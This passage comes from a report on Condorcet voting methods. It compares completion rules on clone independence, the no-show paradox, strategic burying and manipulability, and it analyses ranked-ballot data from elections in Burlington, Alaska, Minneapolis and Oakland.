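| Ranked pairs | yes | yes, apart from some ties | yes | fast, apart from ties |
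| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | fast |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | fast |
| Kemeny | yes | no | yes | slow |
| BallotRank | yes | no | no | fast |

Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks together, in any order, with nobody else between them. Tideman introduced the independence of clones criterion together with the ranked pairs method. The criterion requires that adding or removing a clone never affects whether a candidate outside the group wins, or whether some member of the group does. Under a method that fails it, a party could win or lose an election because of how many candidates it runs.

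Copeland's rule fails because each clone adds another win or defeat. Suppose a clone of B is added right next to B on each of the 100 ballots, and half the voters prefer each of the two. A now beats two candidates instead of one and wins outright, despite having the heaviest defeat. Kemeny's rule fails because every majority against one clone is repeated against the others. If a second B is added right below the original on every ballot in the 21-voter election, the winner changes from A to C, because putting A first now means overriding the majority for B over A twice. Todd and Volić give an example with 19 voters in which adding a clone of BallotRank's winner makes somebody else win.

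In Schulze's method, a clone has the same margins against outsiders as the original, so adding one can't give an outsider a stronger chain to another outsider. Ranked pairs has the same protection unless majorities tie. Holliday and Pacuit recount that Thomas Zavist and Tideman found this problem in 1989 and fixed it by using one voter's ballot to break ties, which gives that voter special influence. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) applies a stricter test, designed to make the protection easy to see. Ranked pairs passes because it proceeds in rounds, adding one majority at a time, while Schulze's method fails because it has no natural rounds.

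Exact clones hardly ever occur among many thousands of ballots. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of the 2000 US presidential election, in which Al Gore probably lost Florida because Ralph Nader ran. Some voters would surely have ranked George W. Bush between Gore and Nader, so Nader was not a clone of Gore, and independence of clones would not strictly have applied. The property is evidence of how a rule generally treats similar candidates, not a guarantee for any real election.

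Most of these rules are monotonic, unlike most run-off procedures, because they have no elimination order that extra support could change. In Schulze's method, moving the winner up on some ballots cannot weaken the winner's strongest chain to a rival or strengthen a rival's chain back, so the winner still wins. Under Kemeny's rule, each such change adds a vote to every ranking with the winner on top, and no other ranking can gain more. The exception is BallotRank, where, in one of Todd and Volić's examples, two voters move a candidate up and the candidate drops from second place to third because the token's other movements also change.

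Computing time is not a problem in ordinary elections. Schulze's method can find all the strongest chains by checking, for each candidate in turn, whether going through that candidate strengthens the chain between any two others. With ten candidates, this takes 720 checks. CIVS estimates that its ranked-pairs rules are slower by a factor roughly equal to the number of candidates, but users notice the difference only with more than 20 candidates. Kemeny's rule is much harder to compute. The number of possible rankings grows from 120 with five candidates to about 2.4 quintillion with 20. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the winner under Kemeny's or Dodgson's rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every large case.

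Ties can also make the ranked pairs winner hard to compute. If several majorities are equal, the winner may depend on the order in which they are considered, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of ties. Holliday and Pacuit had to limit their simulations of ranked pairs for this reason. For the river method, *Conquering the Multiverse* provides an efficient way to find every candidate who would win under some order. Exact ties between majorities are unlikely in a large public election, so the problem mainly affects committees and small online polls.

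## What Condorcet methods give up, and how open they are to strategic voting

A better completion rule can fix some faults of a Condorcet method, but others follow from the Condorcet principle itself. One is that people can sometimes get a better result by not voting.

### When voting backfires

Thirteen people vote on four candidates:

| | 5 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
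| First choice | B | C | A | D |
| Second choice | D | A | B | C |
| Third choice | C | B | D | A |
| Fourth choice | A | D | C | B |

Under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, voters can get a worse result by voting than by staying home. In one four-candidate election, B beats D by 9 votes, C beats A by 9, D beats C by 5, A beats B by 3, and B beats C and D beats A by one vote each. B's only defeat is by 3 votes, so minimax elects B, as do the other two rules. If two more voters both rank the candidates A, B, C, D, A's margin over B rises to 5 and D's margin over C falls to 3. All three rules then elect C, whom both new voters rank below B.

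Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams called this the no-show paradox when they found it in instant-runoff voting. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet method can rule it out when there are four or more candidates and at least 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced the number of voters needed to 12. They translated the question into a very large logical formula and used a computer to search it for contradictions. The proof it found is short enough to check by hand.

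Suppose some Condorcet method never gives voters a worse result because they voted. Of ten voters, three rank the candidates BDCA, three CABD, two ABDC and two DCAB. Swapping A with D and B with C gives the same collection of ballots, so we can assume that A or B wins, because the same argument with the names swapped covers C and D.

1. Two ABCD voters join. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.
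2. Suppose the winner is now A. Two BDCA voters leave. They rank A last, so A must still win, or they would have gained by leaving. An ACDB voter joins, and again A must win. But C now beats every rival by one vote, so a Condorcet method has to elect C.
3. The winner after step 1 must therefore be B. A DCAB voter leaves, and B must still win. Two CABD voters leave, after which the winner must be B or D.
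4. If it is B, two BADC voters join. B must still win, but A now beats everyone.
5. If it is D, an ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join. D must still win, but B now beats everyone.

Every case in the proof leads to a contradiction with at most 12 voters. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, Brandt and colleagues found a Condorcet method, specified by a table with 1.2 million entries, that avoids the no-show paradox. Familiar rules fail with fewer voters, however ties are broken. With four candidates, minimax is subject to the paradox once there are seven voters, and Kemeny's rule once there are four. With three candidates, minimax avoids it if ties always go to the candidate who comes first in a fixed order.

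Plurality voting and the Borda count avoid this problem because a ballot never gives more points to a candidate the voter likes less. Instant-runoff voting has it even with three candidates. In the first example of this report, 45 voters favoured Red, 25 Purple and 30 Blue, and Red won the instant runoff. Six of Blue's supporters, who ranked Purple second and Red last, would have got a better result by staying home, because Blue would then have been eliminated first instead of Purple, and Purple would have beaten Red 49 to 45.

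Purple is the Condorcet winner with or without those six voters, so every Condorcet method would elect Purple either way. In general, if X beats everyone without some voters, and those voters prefer X to Y, then X still beats Y when they vote, so Y cannot become the Condorcet winner. The paradox can therefore affect a Condorcet method only if at least one of the two counts, with those voters or without them, has no Condorcet winner.

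### Districts that agree, and second choices that hurt

A candidate can also win every district and lose the whole election. Suppose 100 people vote in each of two districts:

| | North: 36 | North: 33 | North: 31 | South: 51 | South: 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C | B | A | B |
| Second choice | C | B | A | B | A |
| Third choice | B | A | C | C | C |

The northern majorities form a cycle, in which A beats C 67 to 33, C beats B 69 to 31 and B beats A 64 to 36. A has the narrowest defeat and the highest Borda score, and B has the fewest first choices, so nearly every completion rule elects A. In the south, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 51 to 49. But when officials add the two pairwise tables, B beats A 113 to 87 and C 131 to 69, so every Condorcet method must elect B.

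Whatever completion rule a Condorcet method uses, a candidate can win in each of two districts but lose when the votes are combined. Suppose one district splits evenly among the three rankings of a cycle, and the rule elects one of the candidates. In a second district, that candidate narrowly beats the rival who defeated them in the first, and both beat the third candidate by a large margin. The rival is then the Condorcet winner of the combined vote. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved the general result in 1978 and also found a partial exception. If two districts produce the same complete ranking under Kemeny's rule, the combined count produces it too, because the number of votes agreeing with each ranking adds up across districts.

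Instant-runoff voting can fail in the same way even without a cycle. Suppose Red has 45 first choices in the north, Purple 30 and Blue 25, and Red's and Blue's totals are swapped in the south. If all of Red's and Blue's supporters rank Purple second, Purple wins both districts 55 to 45. But in the combined count, Purple has 60 first choices against 70 for each rival, so it is eliminated first. A Condorcet method would elect Purple, since a candidate who beats every rival in both districts also beats them in the combined count.

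The third problem, and the one that instant-runoff voting avoids, is that adding a second choice to a ballot can make the first choice lose. Suppose 30 voters list only A, 30 only B and 30 only C, while three others vote ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 32 to 31. Any completion rule must pick a winner, so suppose it picks A. If the 30 voters who listed only A now add C as their second choice, C beats B 61 to 32 and still beats A. C is now the Condorcet winner, and A's supporters have made A lose by giving a sincere second choice. The same can happen to B's or C's supporters if the rule picks their candidate instead.

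Under instant-runoff voting, a voter's second choice counts only after their first has been eliminated, so ranking a second choice can never hurt the first. However, instant-runoff voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Under a Condorcet method, ranking a second choice can hurt the first, so voters may leave the rest of the ballot blank to protect their favourite.

The figures from Alaska's special election of August 2022 illustrate the risk. Suppose the 25.5 percent who ranked Peltola first and Begich second had listed only Peltola. Begich, the Condorcet winner on the actual ballots, would then have lost to Palin by 33.5 percent to 28, creating a cycle. His victory over Peltola would have had the smallest margin of the three, so Peltola would have won under minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze's method. If these methods had measured victories by winning votes instead, Palin's 33.5 percent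 would have been the weakest, and Begich would still have won. This is a practical argument for using winning votes when ballots are incomplete, although the 93-voter example shows that no measure removes the problem entirely.

### A winner whom almost nobody ranks first

Suppose 499 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 498 rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, C, A. B beats A 501 to 499 and beats C 502 to 498, so every Condorcet method elects B, even though only three of the 1,000 voters rank B first. This looks absurd to many people, since B may have won simply by giving nobody a reason to object.

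One reply is that the number of first choices depends on who else is running. B would have 502 first choices if A withdrew and 501 if C withdrew. Electing A or C would also leave a majority of voters preferring B, though only a bare majority in this example.

Foley and Maskin offer a less extreme case. They guess how Ohio would have voted in the 2022 US Senate race if the retiring Republican senator, Rob Portman, had run as an independent against the Democrat Tim Ryan and the Republican JD Vance:

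| | 38% | 7% | 9% | 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Ryan | Portman | Portman | Vance |
| Second choice | Portman | Ryan | Vance | Portman |
| Third choice | Vance | Vance | Ryan | Ryan |

Portman has 16 percent of the first choices, but he beats Vance 54 to 46 and Ryan 62 to 38. Foley and Maskin think Americans care so much about first choices because plurality ballots record nothing else. They suggest a ballot on which voters choose between Ryan and Vance, Ryan and Portman, and Portman and Vance, so that nobody reports a first choice. The results would then no longer show how few first choices Portman had, but this wouldn't change how satisfied people are with the outcome.

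The earlier objection about intensity is harder to answer, because the ballots don't show whether the 997 voters who rank B second like B or barely tolerate B. But even the Borda count elects B, with 1,003 points to C's 999 and A's 998.

### Whether pairwise counts throw away too much

Supporters of the Borda count make a different complaint, that the Condorcet principle ignores useful information on the ballots. An example that Condorcet himself used against points systems has 81 voters:

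| | 30 voters | 1 voter | 29 voters | 10 voters | 10 voters | 1 voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | C | A | B | A |

A beats B 41 to 40 and C 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. Both have 11 last places, so any system that gives more points for a first place than for a second puts B ahead of A. Borda defended equal steps between places by arguing that a ballot gives no reason to think one step is larger than another.

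The mathematician Donald Saari has given this view its most developed modern defence. He argues that a group split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB should cancel out, just as two voters with opposite rankings do, because each candidate comes first, second and third equally often. The 81 voters include ten with each of these rankings, and one each with ACB, CBA and BAC, which balance in the same way. Removing these 33 voters leaves 20 with the ranking ABC and 28 with BAC, so B is the obvious winner. On Saari's account, A wins head-to-head only because the pairwise count does not treat balanced groups as ties. The Borda count does, since each balanced group gives every candidate the same number of points.

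The reply is that those 33 voters balance out across all three candidates, but 21 of them prefer A to B and only 12 prefer B to A. If C withdrew, A would beat B 41 to 40 under any ordinary voting rule, so the Borda count elects B only because C, who loses to both by wide margins, is on the ballot. The dispute is therefore about whether a voter's opinion of C is relevant to the choice between A and B. People who think that ranking C between them signals a stronger preference will side with Saari, while people who think a hopeless candidate should not affect the result will side with Condorcet. Foley and Maskin prefer Condorcet voting, but they acknowledge that the Borda count meets a weaker version of Arrow's independence principle, which is arguably easier to justify than the original.

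In practice the lost information seems to matter little. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) built 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys, taken between 1977 and 2008, in which people rated politicians on a numerical scale. It measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating if everyone voted sincerely. The Borda count did so in 95.4 percent of elections, minimax in 95.2 percent, instant-runoff voting in 94.5 percent and plurality voting in 90.3 percent. Adding up the ratings treats one person's 4 as equal to another's, which nobody can verify. But if the figures are even roughly right, the Borda count's advantage over minimax is too small to decide between them.

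### The positive case for majorities

May's theorem, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for two candidates that meets certain basic conditions, has a short proof. If a rule treats all voters alike, only the totals matter. If it also treats both candidates alike, equal totals must produce a tie. If one voter's switch toward a candidate always breaks a tie in that candidate's favour, then whoever has more votes must win. The theorem covers only two candidates, so applying majority voting pair by pair to three or more needs a separate defence.

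Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) starts with five conditions for a voting rule. The rule should never choose a candidate if every voter prefers a particular other one, should treat voters alike, should treat candidates alike, should respect independence of irrelevant alternatives, and should produce a clear winner except in rare ties. No rule meets all five for every possible electorate, so Dasgupta and Maskin asked which rule meets them across the widest range of rankings that voters might hold.

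They proved that if any rule meets the five conditions for a given set of rankings, pairwise majority voting does too. For essentially every other rule, there is also some set of rankings for which majority voting meets the conditions and that rule does not. For the Borda count, single-peaked preferences are one such set. In the earlier example, 60 voters ranked Red, Purple, Blue and 40 ranked Purple, Blue, Red. These rankings fit a line with Purple in the middle. Majority voting elects Red whether or not Blue runs. The Borda count elects Purple if Blue runs and Red if Blue does not, so it breaks the independence condition.

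This result is strong for anyone who accepts the five conditions, but it cannot persuade Saari, because he rejects one of them, independence. It also compares ranges of possible rankings without measuring how often electorates fall within them, and it gives no guidance on what to do when majorities form a cycle.

### Burying a Condorcet winner

All these arguments assume that people vote sincerely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by voting insincerely, provided that at least three candidates can win, voters may hold any ranking, and no single voter dictates the result. This applies to Condorcet methods too, so the useful questions are which kinds of insincere voting work under them and how often.

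If there is a Condorcet winner, voters who prefer another candidate already rank that candidate above the winner, so they cannot improve that comparison. They can change the result only by making the Condorcet winner lose to a third candidate, which means ranking the third candidate above the winner even though they prefer the winner. This is called burying. If it creates a cycle, the completion rule determines whether the tactic helps them.

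Consider 100 voters:

| | 46 voters | 44 voters | 10 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | A | B |
| Third choice | C | C | A |

Suppose B beats A 54 to 46 and beats C 90 to 10. If all 46 of A's supporters then vote A, C, B, C beats B 56 to 44, while A still beats C 90 to 10 and B still beats A 54 to 46. B's majority over A is the smallest in this cycle, so minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method override it and elect A. Black's rule also elects A, because A has 136 Borda points to B's 98 and C's 66. Nanson's rule does the same, because it eliminates B and C for scoring below the average of 100.

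Other rules still elect B, because they remove C and B then beats A. Baldwin's method removes C for having the lowest Borda score, and the instant-runoff hybrids remove C for having only ten first choices. Maskin and Robinette's rule also removes C, because all three candidates tie on its diversity score and C has the fewest first choices.

The methods also differ in how many of A's 46 supporters must bury B to elect A. The plain Borda count requires nine. Black's rule requires 41, because they must first create a cycle. Minimax requires 45, because C's victory over B must also become larger than B's victory over A.

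Baldwin's rule is more open to strategic voting than it looks. If 35 of A's supporters vote C, A, B and the other 11 vote A, C, B, then B has the lowest Borda score and goes out first, and A beats C 55 to 45. This works if between 33 and 37 of them put C first. If 39 or more do so, A goes out first and C, their last choice, beats B.

B's supporters can also retaliate by voting B, C, A. If they do this while A's supporters vote A, C, B, then C beats A 54 to 46 and B 56 to 44. C becomes the Condorcet winner on the ballots even though 90 of the 100 voters like C least. No completion rule can help, because there is no cycle to resolve. This possibility may deter people from burying, but if it doesn't, both sides get a worse result than if everyone had voted sincerely. Plain instant-runoff voting would still eliminate C and elect B.

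### Protection for candidates in the middle

The instant-runoff hybrids protect B because B has many first choices. In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, Durand (2025) calls a candidate a Super Condorcet Winner if they have more than an equal share of the first choices in every group of candidates that includes them. B qualifies, with 44 of 100 among all three candidates, 54 against A and 90 against C. A's supporters can't reduce B's 44 first choices, because none of those ballots are theirs. To eliminate B in the three-way count, they would need A and C to have at least 44 first choices each, but only 56 ballots remain. Durand proves that whenever a Super Condorcet Winner exists, no group can manipulate instant-runoff voting or its Condorcet hybrids.

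A centrist with few first choices lacks this protection. Foley and Maskin consider what would have happened in Alaska if 12 percent of voters had changed their ranking from Peltola, Begich, Palin to Peltola, Palin, Begich. Palin would have beaten Begich 45.5 to 41.5, while Begich still beat Peltola 46 to 43 and Peltola still beat Palin 49 to 45. Peltola would have had the highest Borda score and won under Black's rule. The hybrids would also have elected her, because Begich had only 28 percent of the first choices and would have been eliminated first. Minimax would have elected her if it measured majorities by margins, but not by winning votes.

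Maskin and Robinette's rule protects Begich here. Burying raises Peltola's diversity score from 2 to 3, equal to Begich's, but leaves Palin's at 2. Palin is eliminated and Begich beats Peltola, so Peltola's supporters gain nothing. According to Foley and Maskin, Maskin and Robinette prove that exactly one completion rule resists manipulation when preferences are close enough to single-peaked. They examined 100 ranked-choice state and federal elections in Maine and Alaska with three or more candidates, and preferences were close enough in all of them.

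The guarantee does not cover electorates whose voters divide over several issues, and it offers no protection if two camps bury each other's candidates and make a third the Condorcet winner. The ballots from Maine and Alaska also come from instant-runoff elections, which gave voters no reason to bury anyone. Instant-runoff voting was itself open to strategic voting in Alaska. If 3 percent of voters had switched from ranking Palin first and Begich second to the reverse, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Those voters would have gained by ranking their favourite second, which they would not have needed to do under a Condorcet method.

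### How often manipulation is possible

In their elections built from German surveys, Green-Armytage and colleagues also checked whether any group of voters could have changed the winner to someone they all preferred. The share of elections in which no group could do so was:

| Rule | Safe elections |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting and its Condorcet hybrids | 98.0% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny | 84.6% |
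| Nanson | 84.6% |
| Baldwin | 84.4% |
| Plurality | 77.5% |
| Black | 76.9% |
| Borda | 62.3% |

Adding a Condorcet test, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise applies the original rule, therefore makes instant-runoff voting no more vulnerable to strategic voting here and makes the Borda count considerably less vulnerable. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the test cannot make a rule more vulnerable if the rule lets a united majority elect whomever it wants. Suppose nobody can manipulate such a rule in a particular election. Then no majority prefers another candidate to the winner, since that majority could manipulate the election to elect its candidate. Apart from ties, the winner is therefore the Condorcet winner, and adding the test doesn't change the result. A minority that prefers another candidate, Y, cannot make Y pass the test. It could only create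 a cycle and hope that the original rule elects Y, but the same false ballots would then have worked without the test.

Larger collections of ballots give similar results. Durand used 162 American instant-runoff elections and 2,243 sets of film ratings from Netflix, adding small random changes to produce about 10,000 sets of rankings from each source. A Super Condorcet Winner existed in 96 percent of the sets of election rankings and 94 percent of the sets of film rankings, so the instant-runoff family was safe from strategic voting in at least those percentages of cases.

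Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, explains why rules differ using a model in which a share θ of voters hold one reference ranking and the rest rank the candidates at random. Suppose X is first in the reference ranking and Y's supporters try to defeat X by burying X under Z. About (1 − θ)/2 of all voters prefer Y to X. A share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of all voters have no reason to help, because they rank X above both Y and Z.

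If that second share is more than half, X beats Z whatever Y's supporters do. This happens when θ is above 1/4, and every Condorcet method is then safe. Minimax needs less, because burying must also give X a worse defeat than Y's. It fails whenever θ + (1 − θ)/3 is larger than (1 − θ)/2, or θ is above 1/7. In large electorates, manipulation is almost always possible below a rule's threshold and almost never above it. The thresholds, as percentages of voters, are:

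| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny | 14.3 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Black | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Plurality | 14.3 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
| Borda | 25.0 | 50.0 | 72.7 |

The hybrids have a threshold of zero, like instant-runoff voting, while Split Cycle and bottom-two runoff have the same threshold as minimax. The model is crude, but Durand found that it ordered most rules correctly on both the election and the Netflix data. With at least five candidates, the rates at which minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method were manipulable were within half a percentage point of one another. Resistance to strategy is therefore a good reason to prefer any of these three to Black's rule, but not to choose one of them over another.

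Instant-runoff voting keeps its lead even when voters have no common tendency. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, show this using the impartial culture model. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can manipulate minimax approaches 100%, while the chance for instant-runoff voting stays below a lower limit. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) reports that the advantage of instant-runoff voting and its variants seems to disappear when preferences are single-peaked, as they are when the electorate is arranged along a line. This fits the Alaskan example. In Green-Armytage and colleagues' one-dimensional model, the hybrids also lose first place to a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the fewest last places.

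All these percentages measure how often a group could change the result if it knew everyone else's ballot and coordinated perfectly, so they don't show how often a group would do so. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore prefer to interpret them as a measure of regret, meaning how often a group would discover after a sincere election that it could have done better. In the 100-voter example, burying under minimax would require 45 of A's 46 supporters to cast the same false ballot while B's supporters did nothing in return. Few large groups could manage that, though a party could print voting instructions. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that the long-run effects of burying are poorly understood, because plurality voting, run-offs and instant-runoff voting give voters no reason to try it.

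## What ballots from real elections show

Almost all the ranked ballots available for study come from elections under instant-runoff voting or its multi-seat relative, the single transferable vote. Many election offices publish an anonymous record of every ballot. Anyone can use such a record to fill in the pairwise table, look for a Condorcet winner and check whether that candidate was elected.

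### How often a Condorcet winner exists

Todd and Volić tested BallotRank on four collections of ballots:

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

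The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. The American collection consists of 510 elections to local, state and federal office and 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. The two elections in it without a Condorcet winner were both public, for a Minneapolis city council seat in 2021 and an Oakland school board seat in 2022. Under impartial culture, about a quarter of elections with five candidates would have no Condorcet winner.

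In some of these elections, one candidate had more than half the first choices. Such a candidate beats every rival head-to-head, so including these elections raises the percentage with a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) leaves them out. Of the 182 American elections it covers in which nobody had a first-choice majority, all but the one in Minneapolis had a Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin cite a slightly larger count that also includes the Oakland race, with two exceptions in 185 elections, or 1.1 percent. The American collections overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many elections more than once.

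Scotland's rate of exceptions is a little higher, which could be because its wards are small or because some head-to-head contests are between running mates. Most of its council elections fill three or four seats, and parties often nominate several candidates. *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, a website with results from 2,022 American, Australian and Scottish elections, lists eight ways of reducing each Scottish party to one candidate so that the ballots more closely resemble those of a single-seat election.

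The Australian figures conflict. Todd and Volić took their data from the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and found a Condorcet winner in every election. Foley and Maskin, citing Stephanopoulos's 2024 article, say that of 155 New South Wales elections without a first-choice majority, one, a mayor's race, had no Condorcet winner. They probably misinterpreted the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill. McCune and Wilson, who studied 325 of the same elections, found that this race had a Condorcet winner who lost under instant-runoff voting. Stephanopoulos's abstract, posted on Election Law Blog, says that a Condorcet winner "almost always exists", but that sentence also covers earlier research on American elections, so it doesn't settle the matter.

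Private organisations supply an older set of ballots. Foley and Maskin cite a 2006 finding by Nicolaus Tideman that all 87 elections he studied in British organisations, mostly trade unions, had a Condorcet winner. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (2023), Calia, Conigliari and colleagues processed 69 sets of ballots from Tideman's collection and found a Condorcet winner in only 66. They don't explain the difference, though small electorates and different treatment of ties or incomplete ballots are plausible explanations. Of their 452 political elections, 99.6 percent had a Condorcet winner, much the same as Todd and Volić's figure for the United States.

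### Why small online polls do worse

The online polls come from CIVS, and 5,884 of them (26 percent) had no Condorcet winner. The share with a cycle may be smaller, because a tie for the lead can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić don't report how many polls had ties.

Ties are common in small groups. If two options are equally popular and ten people vote, the chance of an exact tie is 25 percent. With 32 voters it is 14 percent, and with 5,000 it is about 1 percent. When only two people vote and both rank every option, there is no Condorcet winner unless they have the same favourite. Small groups also produce more cycles by chance, because a few unusual ballots can reverse a majority and because the typical poll has more options than the typical election.

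Ties and tiny electorates therefore plausibly explain much of the gap between polls and public elections, but their exact share can't be calculated from the published totals. The choice of polls matters too. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the site, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of one set of nonpolitical polls. Even the lower figure of 73.6 percent is above what impartial culture predicts for large electorates with nine options.

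### Two Condorcet winners who lost

In March 2009 Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. The main candidates were the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, reproduce the ballots as they stood after the count had eliminated two weaker candidates:

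| | Kiss first | Montroll first | Wright first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss second | – | 1,332 | 495 |
| Montroll second | 2,043 | – | 1,513 |
| Wright second | 371 | 767 | – |
| No second choice | 568 | 455 | 1,289 |
| Total | 2,982 | 2,554 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest votes and was eliminated, after which Kiss beat Wright 4,314 to 4,064. But 1,513 of Wright's voters had ranked Montroll second. Adding them to Montroll's own 2,554 voters, he beats Kiss head-to-head, 4,067 to 3,477. He also beats Wright, 4,597 to 3,668. Plurality voting would have elected Wright, instant-runoff voting elected Kiss, and any Condorcet method would have elected Montroll.

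If 372 of the 1,513 Wright supporters who ranked Montroll second had ranked him first, Wright would have been eliminated instead of Montroll, and they would have got their second choice, because Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Kiss could also have lost by gaining first-choice votes. If 450 people who voted only for Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second had voted only for Kiss, Wright would have been eliminated and Kiss would have lost to Montroll. Montroll beats both rivals head-to-head in the actual election and in both altered versions, so a Condorcet method would elect him in each.

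The same thing happened to Begich in Alaska's special election of August 2022. Graham-Squire and McCune give the full ballot counts:

| | Begich first | Palin first | Peltola first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich second | – | 34,078 | 47,407 |
| Palin second | 27,070 | – | 4,647 |
| Peltola second | 15,478 | 3,659 | – |
| No second choice | 11,262 | 21,237 | 23,733 |
| Total | 53,810 | 58,974 | 75,787 |

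After Begich's elimination, Peltola beat Palin 91,265 to 86,044. Head-to-head, Begich beats Palin 101,217 to 63,621 and Peltola 87,888 to 79,446. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text has him beating Peltola by more, 93,052 to 79,558, but their own ballot counts add up to the smaller win, which also fits Foley and Maskin's rounded 46 to 43 percent.)

This election also contained a no-show paradox. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by about 3,000 votes. Those voters would then have got their second choice instead of their third.

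The same three candidates ran again in Alaska in November, along with a fourth who took less than 2 percent of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and she won again. Graham-Squire and McCune think higher turnout was the most likely reason for her gains.

### Two public elections with a cycle

Ward 2 of Minneapolis elected a council member in November 2021. Five candidates ran and voters could rank three. Once Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, who each lost to all of the other three, had gone out, the ballots were:

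| | Arab first | Gordon first | Worlobah first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab second | – | 801 | 1,088 |
| Gordon second | 908 | – | 1,299 |
| Worlobah second | 756 | 1,177 | – |
| No second choice | 1,572 | 822 | 492 |
| Total | 3,236 | 2,800 | 2,879 |

Yusra Arab beats Cam Gordon 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beats Robin Worlobah 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beats Arab 4,056 to 4,037. McCune and McCune knew of no earlier documented cycle of this kind in an American political election. The instant-runoff count eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes, although more voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah.

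A cycle can also occur among losing candidates without affecting who wins under a Condorcet method. McCune and McCune found this in two 2021 New York City council primaries, for districts 27 and 32, where a Condorcet winner beat every candidate in the cycle.

The Oakland school board election for District 4, in November 2022, had three official candidates, so voters could rank all of them. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates:

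| | Hutchinson first | Manigo first | Resnick first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson second | – | 4,194 | 3,095 |
| Manigo second | 3,563 | – | 3,180 |
| Resnick second | 2,337 | 2,150 | – |
| No second choice | 2,327 | 1,846 | 3,740 |
| Total | 8,227 | 8,190 | 10,015 |

Mike Hutchinson beats Nick Resnick 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beats Pecolia Manigo 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beats Hutchinson 11,370 to 11,322.

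Oakland's officials also declared the wrong winner at first. The counting software had the wrong setting, so it left out 235 ballots on which the voter had skipped the first ranking or given it to a write-in candidate. Without those ballots, Hutchinson was 41 votes behind Manigo instead of 37 ahead. The software eliminated him, and Resnick beat Manigo and took office. The county found the mistake in late December, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023. The error did not cause the cycle, which appears in the corrected count.

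### Whom the completion rules would have elected

The table below compares the completion rules on the two sets of three-candidate ballots above. For the rules that need Borda scores, two unranked candidates split the remaining point equally.

| Rule | Minneapolis | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, by margins | Arab | Hutchinson |
| The same three, by winning votes | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
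| Kemeny | Arab | Hutchinson |
| BallotRank | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Nanson | Arab | Hutchinson |
| Baldwin | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Instant-runoff hybrids | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Maskin and Robinette | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Black | Arab | Resnick |
| Bottom-two runoff | Arab | Resnick |
| Copeland | three-way tie | three-way tie |

In Oakland, most rules elect Hutchinson, whose only head-to-head loss was by 48 votes. Black's rule and bottom-two runoff elect Resnick, who had by far the most first choices but lost to Hutchinson by 256 votes.

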